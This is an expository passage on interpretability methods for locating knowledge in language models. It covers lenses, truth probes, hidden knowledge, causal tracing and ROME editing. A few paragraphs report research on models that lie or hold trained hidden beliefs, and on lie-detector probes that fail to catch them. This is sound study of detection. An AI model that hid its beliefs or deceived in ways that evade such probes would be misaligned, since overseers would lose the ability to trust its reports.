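The betting argument can therefore count against a reading, but passing the test is only weak evidence for it. A stricter test would group prompts by their readings. Among prompts where the lens gives its leading answer 70% at layer 20, the output should also give that answer 70% on average. The fake-news models from the last section would probably fail, because their final layers tended to lower confidence that had risen too high.

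### Probes that judge whether a statement is true

A lens decodes the next word of an unfinished sentence, while a truth probe scores a complete statement as true or false. The probe can therefore score "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", which a lens can't. But whoever writes the statement has to supply the answer. The model has already processed the word "Canberra" when the probe is applied, so a high score for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" doesn't show that "Canberra" comes up when the model answers the question itself.

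In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained truth probes on labelled statements and reported high accuracy. Their statements included "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned something that coincided with truth in the original statements. Herrmann and Levinstein expect other coincidences to be harder to remove. For example, almost every statement with an uncontroversial label is easy to check online, so a probe could learn whether online sources confirm a statement instead of whether it is true.

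Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" state and the average "No" state, so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last. It then looks for a linear probe that minimises

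[ p(yes) − (1 − p(no)) ]² + [ the smaller of p(yes) and p(no) ]²

where p(yes) is the probability the probe gives to the text that ends in "Yes", and p(no) the probability it gives to the other. The first term rewards probabilities that add up to one, and the second rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but give 0.25.

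On ten datasets, averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made both answers equally common. This simple adjustment removes about half of CCS's advantage over the raw answers. In one model, UnifiedQA, putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt lowered the accuracy of the adjusted answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This prefix had little effect on most of the other models. The datasets mostly test judgements about a text in the prompt, such as the sentiment of a review, so these results provide little evidence about stored facts.

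Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can have zero CCS loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. If the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, it is perfectly consistent and confident. Its loss is then zero, even if the property has nothing to do with the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, because the proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them.

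"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested CCS probes on prompts about film reviews, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many of them learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Inserting the opinion of a character called Alice had a similar effect, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. The paper notes that the probe might have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, not Alice's opinion itself.

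A subtler test used a prompt in which Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's answer about a new company. Those probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. Other unsupervised methods still gave the correct topic.

Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to outlast CCS. A model that predicts text well needs to represent what many different people believe, and any one person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding consistency requirements won't separate the model's own view from a character's. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained to detect lies have a similar problem. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy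 theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when the probes had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

### Scoring the two methods

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like representation, including accuracy, coherence and uniformity. All four come in degrees. Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions we'd expect the model to get right, but it allows false beliefs elsewhere, so the standard doesn't define belief as truth. Coherence requires beliefs to fit together, for instance across rephrasings, negations and sentences joined by "and". Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects.

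The fourth standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. In the paper's example, researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards representing the sentence as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was probably using the representation as a belief.

| Standard | Lens reading | Truth probe |
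|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Often good in later layers, poor in early ones | Often high on statements like those in its training data |
| Coherence | Weak, because it gives probabilities to words and not to statements | Testable, but several probes fail on negations |
| Uniformity | Good across subjects, but limited to answers that a single token can identify | Mixed, because the direction for truth can differ between similar kinds of statement |
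| Use | Good in some cases, where changing a word's direction changes the answer | Uncertain, and often untested |

The lens's low score on coherence is hard to improve. Its probability for "Canberra" also depends on words such as "the", which don't name a rival city. Comparing only the city names would help, but the lens would still give no probability for a combined claim such as "Canberra is the capital and Sydney is the largest city".

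Probes do less well on uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative phrasings. Herrmann and Levinstein take this as weak evidence against a single representation of truth. They add that better methods could restore uniformity by showing where to look for each kind of statement.

The two methods have nearly opposite weaknesses, so a researcher could combine them. A lens can suggest which answer is active while the model responds, and a probe can test whether the model treats that answer as true in a statement. If both methods indicated Canberra and the same intervention changed both results, that would be better evidence than either result alone, though the belief could still be that of a character the model is playing.

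### Hidden factual knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid the word "belief" and ask whether a model has more factual knowledge than its outputs express. They define knowledge by comparing answers. For a question q and a way of scoring answers S,

K(q; S) = share of pairs (right answer a, wrong answer b) for which S(q, a) > S(q, b)

An external score can use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while an internal score can also use the hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

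They tested three models, each with roughly 8 to 9 billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the right one if it was missing, and had another language model label the answers. Their internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. The external scores were the model's probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and its probability of replying "True" when asked if the answer is correct.

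One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, probably because BMW has an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The right answer scored higher than the wrong one in three pairs when scored by the probability of writing the answer, in five when scored by the probability of "True", and in all eight when scored by the probe.

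On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. That figure falls to 7.2% if the right answer must also have a probability below 1%.

These last figures are less surprising if the probe had only a few wrong answers to rank below the right one. In the Volvo example, Gemma gave only five different answers in all its attempts. If all five had been wrong, a random ranking would still have put the right answer first one time in six. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, so the probe is better than random overall. But some of the 9% could be luck on questions with few candidates.

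A probe could also learn patterns in the answers themselves. Products often carry their maker's name, so on questions about manufacturers the probe could learn to score an answer higher if it repeats a word from the question, such as "Volvo". It would then rank the Volvo answers correctly even if the model had not stored who makes the Volvo B58.

Hidden knowledge in this sense is also different from a late reversal. The probe reads the model's state when "Volvo Buses" is already in the text, so the model may recognise an answer that it can't recall. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The result doesn't show that "Volvo Buses" led at an intermediate layer while the model was writing "BMW". They used one wording per question and didn't check related facts, so their measure covers accuracy but little of coherence. It also doesn't test use.

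Gekhman and colleagues credit Orgad and colleagues with first evidence, from 2024, that a probe can pick better answers from 30 that a model has generated. They also cite 2023 work by Liu, Casper and colleagues showing that probes and a model's own prompted judgements don't always agree. Gekhman and colleagues add a common scale for both, so they can measure the size and direction of a disagreement.

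### What the final logits already contain

A probe can be more accurate than the model's answers even when the output layer hasn't lost the information. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right on half. A linear probe on the model's states, tested on forms of argument that it hadn't trained on, scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one 96% of the time.

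The model said "YES" to everything because the difference between its logits for "YES" and "NO" was always above zero. That difference still ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89% of the time, so what looks like hidden knowledge was already present in the output scores. If valid conclusions scored around 6 and invalid ones around 4, for example, a cut-off of 0 would accept both, but a cut-off of 5 would separate them. When Villuri and colleagues fitted a new cut-off on other forms of argument, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly by shifting the scores so that the original cut-off fell in the middle.

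The probe's lead over the logits shrank from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The largest model also gave 113 free-form replies, out of 1,200, that contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Scoring only by correct answers would class those replies as ignorance.

Villuri and colleagues also built a task in which the model follows an ant's moves on a grid. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the logits 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, so the model's states contained more information than the logits showed. On long paths, they scored only 0.58 and 0.54, which suggests that the model hadn't worked out the ant's position at all.

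They conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. That conclusion is too strong for facts. A constant preference for "YES" can't explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found, because K compares the scores of answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order. A more serious challenge to claims of hidden knowledge is their finding that, when models wrote their own answers, a classifier using just ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes on new kinds of problem. Researchers should compare their probes with a classifier like this before attributing a result to the hidden states.

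The external scores may also be too narrow. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed models an image and asked about one object, for example whether there was a blue sphere. The logits for "yes" and "no" mostly reflected things that affect the answer, such as noise in the image. But probes trained on a larger set of top logits could also predict the sphere's material and size, which were not part of the question. For some properties, these logits were as informative as tuned lens readings across all layers.

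Gekhman and colleagues' definition allows an external score to use any of the model's token probabilities, but they tested only three simple scores. A probe trained on many final logits would be a fairer comparison for the probe on hidden states. If the two performed equally well, the final logits would contain the knowledge missing from the model's answer.

Some studies predict only whether the model's answer is right. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this with about 75% accuracy from internal signals, including how uncertain a lens's reading is and how highly the lens ranks the model's chosen word. Features from the logit lens worked about as well as those from the tuned lens. For Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, accuracy was 78.2% with the logit lens, compared with 78.9% from asking the model how confident it was in its answer. As Gekhman and colleagues also point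 out, signs of doubt about "Sydney" don't show that the state contains "Canberra".

Even these signals may reflect the question more than the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on a different model's states did about as well in most cases. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's difficulties are a good guide to another's. When only one model was right, probes on a model's own states did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics. This small advantage for facts grew from the early and middle layers on, which fits the idea that each model retrieves its own stored facts. The probes predict whether the model will succeed, but they don't identify the right answer when it fails.

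### Testing against a belief that is already known

These methods would be easier to judge if we knew what a model believed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to create models with known beliefs by training 13 reasoning models to have hidden beliefs that show up in their written reasoning and carry over to new tasks. On ordinary models prompted to lie, four kinds of lie detector worked better the more capable the model was. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on internal states or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

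In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) infers a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs rather than its internal states, treats it as a degree of belief, and checks whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, the quantity predicts responses well enough that Smolin considers the description useful. This weakens one of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for turning to internal states, which was that they thought a language model's behaviour was too limited to infer beliefs from.

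An estimate of this kind could also settle some disputes over lens readings. Researchers could use many other prompts to measure how strongly a model favours Canberra over Sydney as Australia's capital, and do the same for several hundred other facts. They could then check whether layer 20 or the output matches these estimates more often on prompts where the two disagree. If the output usually matched better, "Canberra" at layer 20 would look more like a provisional answer than a belief.

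## From a readable answer to the place where knowledge is used

When a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", the location of that fact can mean four different places. Some of the model's weights store the association between the building and the city. During a run, some layers retrieve it from those weights and write it into the residual stream. A lens can decode the fact at some layer and position. And at some point the computation selects "Seattle" as the output rather than an alternative such as "Portland".

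A lens shows only where the answer becomes readable. The other three places can be many layers away or at a different word in the prompt.

### How a model retrieves "Seattle"

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how GPT-J and the largest GPT-2 model process prompts of this kind. It used about 1,200 prompts per model, all completed correctly by that model, and described recall in three steps.

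In the Space Needle example, the tokenizer splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so "le" is the subject's last token. In the early layers, MLPs add many attributes associated with the building to the state at "le", a process the paper calls enrichment. Next, information about the relation, "is in the city of", passes to the last position, "of". Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract "Seattle" from the state at "le" and write it at "of".

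To find the layers at which information reaches the last position, the researchers blocked that position's attention to chosen words. They set the attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weights zero, across a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which carry the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%. This effect peaked at earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

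For the enrichment step, they decoded the state at the last subject token with the logit lens and counted how many of the top 50 words appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the list at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs at that position cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention there cut it by less than 30%.

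For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, decoding only the attention output at the last position gave the model's answer in at least one layer. Decoding only the MLP output did so for 31.3% of prompts.

Suppose that in a 40-layer model, MLPs in layers 4 to 12 contain the weights that link the Space Needle to Seattle, and write their output at the token "le". An attention head at layer 24 moves "Seattle" to "of", and another at layer 30 adds to that signal. At "of", the logit lens ranks "Seattle" first only from layer 27, because "the" ranks first until then. The tuned lens ranks "Seattle" first from layer 18, because the building's name has reached "of" by then and the lens has learned which city goes with it. The model neither stores nor retrieves the fact at layer 18 or layer 27. Those layers also don't show which components decide the output, since the head at layer 30 might still bring in "Seattle"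 if we removed the one at layer 24.

Reading the state at "le" instead wouldn't solve the problem. When attention extracted an answer, the answer's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000. A few answers ranked very far down could inflate that average, but someone who looked only at the top 50 words would often miss information the model was about to use.

The early MLPs may not be the only place where facts are stored, either. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. These figures are approximate because they applied the weights to the tokens' plain embeddings, not to the enriched states that the heads receive. If the figures are roughly right, the heads that extract a fact can also store part of it.

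The account describes how two older models process questions they answer correctly. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs play the key role in factual recall in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models concentrate factual associations more in attention. A newer model may therefore differ from GPT-J in which type of component matters for recall, as well as in which layer.

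### Causal tracing and what editing says about it

Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for the internal states that carry a fact. It takes three runs, which Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate with the Space Needle:

1. Run the model on the ordinary prompt and save its internal states. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
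2. Run it again with random noise in the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model can hardly tell which building the prompt is about. "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite the state at one position and layer with the saved one and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

effect = ( p(restored) − p(noisy) ) / ( p(ordinary) − p(noisy) )

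If restoring a state raises the probability of "Seattle" to 0.4, its effect is 0.399 / 0.922, or 0.43. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer often has little effect.

A large effect means that the restored state carries enough information to recover the answer, not that the weights at that layer store the fact. For example, copying the whole residual stream at "of" after the last layer would return the probability to exactly 0.923, because the next-word prediction depends on nothing else, even though the model doesn't store its geographical knowledge there.

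Meng and colleagues used averaged tracing results to choose where to edit facts. Their editing method, ROME, changes one matrix W in one MLP by adding a matrix of rank one. Such an edit has the form

(W + u · vᵀ) · k = W · k + u · (vᵀk)

where k is the vector that the matrix receives. If vᵀk is 1 when the subject is the Space Needle and close to 0 otherwise, the layer works as before except that it adds u whenever the Space Needle comes up. If u favours "Paris", the model now places the building in Paris.

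If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success across these facts was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

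ROME left little for tracing to explain, because its edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. The other experiments, which covered four editing methods and four further tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact, didn't have this problem. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing explained at most a further 3.2%. Tracing hardly helped with erasure, and this result is the hardest to dismiss because removing a fact should depend on where it is. Tracing did best on an artificial task that copies its own set-up, forcing the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject.

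They suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. In the rank-one formula, if "Seattle" leads "Paris" by 6 points and u adds 10 points to "Paris", then "Paris" wins whether the original fact came from layer 6 or layer 16. They admit that this explanation is surprising, since reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it, and they leave the hypothesis for others to test.

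Causal tracing did correctly identify the last subject token, and ROME works better on average when it edits there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues accept this and don't think their results invalidate tracing. They think tracing shows which states carry a fact during a run, which is a separate question from where a change to the weights would alter the output. I find that persuasive. But researchers often test a claim about where a fact is stored by editing the model there, and if an edit can succeed in the wrong place, its success can't confirm the claim. The study covers only two models of up to 6 billion parameters and short English prompts, so larger models could differ.

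### Where recall goes wrong

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) examines which step fails when a model gives a wrong answer. Yu, Cao and colleagues ran about 80,000 factual prompts through three models and used the logit lens to decode what each MLP wrote at the last subject token. If the right answer didn't reach the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, they classed the mistake as an enrichment error, meaning that the model hadn't retrieved the fact. Otherwise, they classed it as an extraction error, meaning that the model had retrieved the fact but failed to select it.

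| Model | Prompts answered correctly | Share of errors from enrichment | Share of errors from extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Enrichment errors tended to involve obscure subjects and produce nonsensical answers. In extraction errors, the subject was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia would be an example.

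An extraction error may not appear as a late reversal. "Canberra" could be in the state at "Australia" but never reach "is". A lens at "is" would then show "Sydney" rising with no competing answer. This could have happened in many of the failures that Jiang and colleagues studied, where the right answer's probability stayed low at the last position in every layer, even though the model answered correctly when the question was worded differently.

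The 1% threshold is easy to pass, though. In Llama-2, an answer passes if it ranks among the top 320 words in at least one of 32 layers. If its rank in each layer were random and independent, it would pass 27.5% of the time (1 − 0.99³²). Real layers aren't independent, but a familiar city could reach the top 320 for almost any building, so some "extraction errors" may involve facts the model never had.

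Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J makes so many enrichment errors because it lacks general knowledge. But GPT-J answered slightly more prompts correctly than Pythia, which made far fewer enrichment errors. The difference in errors may instead arise because the logit lens reads one model's MLPs better than the other's.

They also ran a causal test, adding noise to the subject until the model no longer strongly preferred its wrong answer, then restoring single states from the original run to see which ones brought the error back. For enrichment errors, these were mostly lower-layer MLP outputs. This supports their account better than the decoding does, although they still used the threshold to sort the errors.

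### Why the contributions don't add up

Researchers can split the final score for "Seattle" into what each head and MLP adds to it directly. This breakdown does not necessarily show which components store the fact.

The MLPs that enrich the subject don't appear on this list because they write at "le", and the list contains only what components write at "of". In the three-step account, their whole effect passes through the heads that later read the state at "le", so the list counts that effect as the heads' contribution.

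A component can also write something that a later one erases, as Dao and colleagues described in 2023. Suppose an MLP at layer 10 adds 4 to the score for "Seattle" because a head at layer 15 uses the information for another purpose, and a head at layer 16 then subtracts the 4. The list shows a large positive contribution to "Seattle" and a large negative one, but together they have no direct effect on the answer. A lens would show "Seattle" rising at layer 10 and falling at layer 16, which looks like the suppression of a known fact. To check whether the layer 16 head is erasing the MLP's output, a researcher can remove the MLP's contribution and see whether the head stops subtracting 4.

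Models can also compensate for a missing part, as McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023. Suppose a head at layer 24 adds 5 to "Seattle" and one at layer 30 adds 1. If we remove the layer 24 head, the layer 30 head finds "Seattle" missing and adds 4 instead. The score falls by only 2:

direct effect = 5, but total effect = 5 − (4 − 1) = 2

Both numbers are correct. The direct effect measures what the head contributes in an ordinary run, and the total effect measures how much the model depends on it. Removing the other head while holding the layer 30 head at its original output would recover the 5.

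One way to limit compensation is to intervene on many layers at once. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* to measure how firmly a model holds its answer. They took the word that the Jacobian lens most often ranked first in the last ten layers, then pushed the state along that word's direction in all ten. Their measure is the smallest push, relative to the length of the state, that changes the answer.

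Wrong answers took a smaller push to change than right ones in all three models and on all five sets of questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the average push needed was 0.127 for right answers and 0.043 for wrong ones. The size of the push detected errors only modestly well, scoring between 56 and 75 on a scale where 50 is chance. The push also acts close to the output, and its size correlates with ordinary measures of confidence, so it may partly reflect how far the leading answer is ahead. It measures how easily the output changes and doesn't show which weights hold the fact.

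### Facts that take two steps

In the question about the animal that spins webs, the model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can look up the number of legs. If the weights that link spiders to eight legs are in layers 4 to 12, and "spider" appears in the residual stream only at layer 20, it appears too late for those layers to use it. The model gets the answer wrong unless later layers also hold the fact.

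Biran and colleagues argued in 2024 that models get some two-step questions wrong because they resolve the first step too late. Copying the state from layer 20 back into layer 4 of a new run would test this, because the early layers could then process "spider". If the model then answered "8", it had both facts in the original run but too few layers left to combine them.

Results from Anthropic's models also suggest that each step of a calculation uses some of the model's layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The Jacobian lens first ranked 21 highest at around 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the intermediate values affected the answer at the same depths. This is only one calculation, but 49 appeared so late that few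 layers were left for a fourth step.

In the same work, Gurnee and colleagues tested how much of an intermediate concept's effect on the answer depends on the directions that the Jacobian lens reads. For 90 two-step questions, they built a vector for the unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that imply the concept. They then split this vector into a combination of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it for the lens part of another concept changed the answer to match that concept in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the concept's lens directions at their original values.

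For these questions, the small readable part of the state had most of the effect on the model's answers. This shows why a state's variance is a poor guide to what the model uses.

### When a fact bypasses the lens

To see which abilities depend on these directions, the researchers suppressed them in Claude Sonnet 4.5. At every position in the text, they zeroed the state's components along the ten most active Jacobian-lens directions, across a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They didn't suppress the directions of words that the intact model ranked among its ten most likely next words, because that could simply delete the answer.

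The intact model answered nearly all two-step questions correctly, but suppression over the widest band reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. On ordinary text, suppression changed its next-word predictions far less at most positions. Across 14 tasks, suppression hardly affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment or judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. Performance on multi-step reasoning, translation, summarising and analogies fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, which suggests that the written steps replaced the suppressed ones.

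The model seems to need these directions for more than reasoning, because its score also fell below Haiku 4.5's on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. MMLU includes the right answer among its options, so the model only has to recognise it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use stored facts to recognise an answer without these directions, but not that it can recall one without them.

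The loss on TriviaQA has at least two possible causes. Some of its questions may describe their subject indirectly, which would make them two-step questions. The suppression could also remove the answer before the model extracts it. For example, "Seattle" might be among the strongest directions at "le", where it isn't a likely next word, so the rule that protects likely next words wouldn't apply.

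The model clearly does use the lens directions to recall some one-step facts. When the researchers replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction in prompts about France's capital, language or continent, the model answered for China. Swaps between countries gave the matching answer in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words at normal strength gave it in none of 48. The model may handle small numbers in a way that the lens doesn't read, so it can process even facts of similar difficulty in different ways.

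Two further experiments separate "readable" from "used" in both directions. In one, the model read passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in every task. Swapping its direction for that of "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, and changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it had to name an author. But the swap made no difference to two other tasks: the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. These results held over eight passages.

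The other experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its own lines at about the right column, which requires some record of the line's length, yet the lens showed almost no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties then changed one answer from "46" to "65" but didn't move the line breaks. So the model placed its line breaks using information that the lens didn't show. Neither task is factual recall, but a fact could also affect an output without appearing in the lens.

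Even one concept's direction can have different effects at different depths. In 63 tests, a sentence hinted at something such as France, and the model had to name either that country or any other country. Removing the "France" direction late in the network, between 75% and 92% of its depth, made the model less likely to produce "France" in both tasks. Removing it between 38% and 54% hardly affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. So the layer at which a model uses the concept "France" depends on what it uses the concept for.

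### What a claim about location needs

A claim about where a fact is should say which of the four places it means, and at which word of the prompt as well as which layer. Each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| These weights store the fact | Changing them removes the fact under several wordings and leaves similar facts alone, while equal changes to other weights don't | An edit can override a fact that other weights store |
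| The model retrieves the fact here | Blocking these components keeps the answer out of the later states that normally carry it | The answer arrives by another route, or later layers compensate |
| The answer is readable here | Lenses with different weaknesses agree, and the reading changes with the question | A trained lens can work out the answer itself |
| This state decides the output | Replacing the answer in this state changes the output to match, and an equally large random change doesn't | The state may matter for one task and not for another |

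The comparison with random changes matters because many changes to a model can lower the probability of the correct answer. If removing five chosen heads lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 90% to 30%, but removing five random heads lowers it to 35%, the result is not strong evidence that the chosen heads have a special role. It also helps to check whether the probability moved to other cities or to unrelated words. A shift to unrelated words would suggest that the ablation disrupted the model's processing of the whole sentence, not just its recall of the fact.

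Averages over many facts can also mislead. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J one at a time. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, which editing methods usually change. Some peaked at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20. If half of a model's facts trace to layer 2 and half to layer 18, the average is layer 10, even though no fact traces to that layer.
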